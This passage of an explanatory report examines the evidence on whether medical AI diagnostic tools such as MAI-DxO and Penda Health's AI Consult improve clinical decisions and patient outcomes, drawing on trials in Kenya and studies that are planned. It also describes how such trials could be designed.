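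The trial is weaker evidence about MAI-DxO than about ordinary chatbots. The participants were acting out somebody else's illness, and they had to decide what to type. MAI-DxO and AMIE ask the questions, which probably helps patients mention things they would have left out. A study of people with their own symptoms was more encouraging. Cotte and colleagues found that an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care, according to Cheng's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (2026).

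The Oxford result matters more for Microsoft's consumer products, which receive tens of millions of health questions a day, according to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*.

### Whether clinicians act on good advice

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes as they type. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing.

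*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the notes instead, the reductions looked larger, at 19% and 22%, so measuring the benefit only with a language model may overstate it.

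The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and the county government. A later trial, led by researchers outside both companies, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had experts review 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. The experts judged 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

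McDuff and colleagues saw a similar loss on CPC cases, where AMIE alone did better than the physicians who used it. AI advice can help when doctors have time for it. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports a randomized trial on patient cases in which physicians with a chatbot made safer decisions than those without one but took longer. In Kenya, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult.

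The design of the tool matters too. Clinicians had to click a button to use an earlier version of AI Consult, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda also preferred fast answers to the extra ability of a slower reasoning model. Speed could be a problem for MAI-DxO, whose panel writes out a discussion before every request.

### Whether patients get better

The randomized trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out.

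It may seem odd that the raw figures slightly favour the group without AI while the adjusted ones favour the group with it. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics, as they were here. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
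| Clinic with sicker patients | 32 failures in 800 (4.0%) | 10 in 200 (5.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 in 200 (1.0%) | 12 in 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 34 in 1,000 (3.4%) | 22 in 1,000 (2.2%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse in the total, because most of its patients were at the clinic where failures are common.

Clinicians with AI Consult had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan, but their patients' health didn't measurably improve. This is the clearest conflict with the simulations. SDBench cases end at the diagnosis, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a better diagnosis improves a patient's health.

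Part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care, since AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. For example, the trial found no significant difference in whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics. In both groups, 98% of patients recovered without treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Most had infections or fevers, many of which go away on their own.

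Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to show. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician, Njeri, who referred a child to a specialist after an alert from AI Consult. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Without the alert, Njeri would have sent him home, and he might have seemed no worse two weeks later.

The lack of a clear health benefit in Kenya is therefore weak evidence against MAI-DxO. The system performs best on rare, serious diseases, for which the right diagnosis can matter far more than it does for a sore throat. But few patients in an ordinary clinic have these diseases, so a benefit would be harder to demonstrate there.

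### The study planned in Boston

Microsoft plans a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess, which will follow new patients instead of using old records. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Reuters says the study aims to test how well MAI-DxO can triage patients in emergency department waiting rooms. Microsoft has not given a start date, and neither report mentions a registration, the number of patients or the main outcome.

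A triage nurse has to decide how long a patient can safely wait, often without knowing the diagnosis, whereas MAI-DxO's task on SDBench is to make the diagnosis. The models in the Oxford trial were far better at naming a condition than at choosing what to do about it. The AMIE study doesn't show how well a model can triage, because clinic staff ruled out emergencies before patients used AMIE.

MAI-DxO will also have less information. It solved Case 18-2025 with a biopsy and a mutation test, which aren't available in a waiting room. The questions-only variant is probably the closest to this task of the setups Microsoft has tested.

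Keeping the physicians' assessments independent avoids the problem in the AMIE study, where the doctor's final diagnosis could reflect the AI system's suggestion. But agreement alone can't show who is right. If MAI-DxO and the physicians disagreed about 30 of 200 patients, the researchers would need to find out what happened to those 30. And if the physicians never see MAI-DxO's assessment, the study can't show whether it would help them.

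Studies of other triage tools have measured more direct outcomes. Cheng's *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Taylor and colleagues found nurses with an AI tool were better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and that patients moved through the department faster. In its study, Microsoft could count how many seriously ill patients MAI-DxO would have left waiting and how many others it would have moved ahead of them unnecessarily.

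### The Mayo Clinic model

Microsoft is also developing a medical AI model with Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. The two organisations said it should support earlier and more accurate diagnoses (Olsen, *Mayo's latest AI bet*, 2026). Mayo is contributing clinical data and will own the model. According to Microsoft AI, Mayo's hospitals will use it first, and others will get access after it has been validated.

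For now, this adds data but no evidence of benefit. Mayo's records follow patients over time, so unlike published cases with settled answers, they could show which early diagnoses later proved wrong. A better medical model might also make MAI-DxO more accurate, since most of its accuracy comes from the base model. But that would be a different system, so a result from Boston with another base model would not automatically apply to it.

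### The outcome that would support claims about care

Arjun Manrai, who co-wrote the study that tested o1 on emergency patients, told Harvard Magazine that researchers need to run rigorous prospective trials (*AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*). To support a claim that MAI-DxO improves care, a trial would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without it and measure what happens to their patients. A suitable main outcome would be death, serious harm or an unplanned return to hospital within 90 days. The trial should also add up the actual bills, including those for tests and treatment after a false alarm.

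If MAI-DxO reduced the share of patients with one of these bad outcomes from 5% to 4%, such a trial would need about 13,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if researchers assigned patients in groups by doctor, as they did in the Kenyan trial.

A smaller trial could enrol people whose doctors have been unable to diagnose them, and measure how many get a correct diagnosis within three months. If MAI-DxO raised that share from 40% to 55%, about 340 patients would be enough to detect the difference. The result would support a narrower claim, about diagnosis rather than health, but these patients most resemble the NEJM cases. Researchers would need to confirm each diagnosis without relying on MAI-DxO's opinion. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, used at two Nigerian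 clinics. On-site physicians saw the same patients as the health workers and judged the health workers' plans without knowing which ones a language model had helped to revise. Laboratory tests provided a further check.
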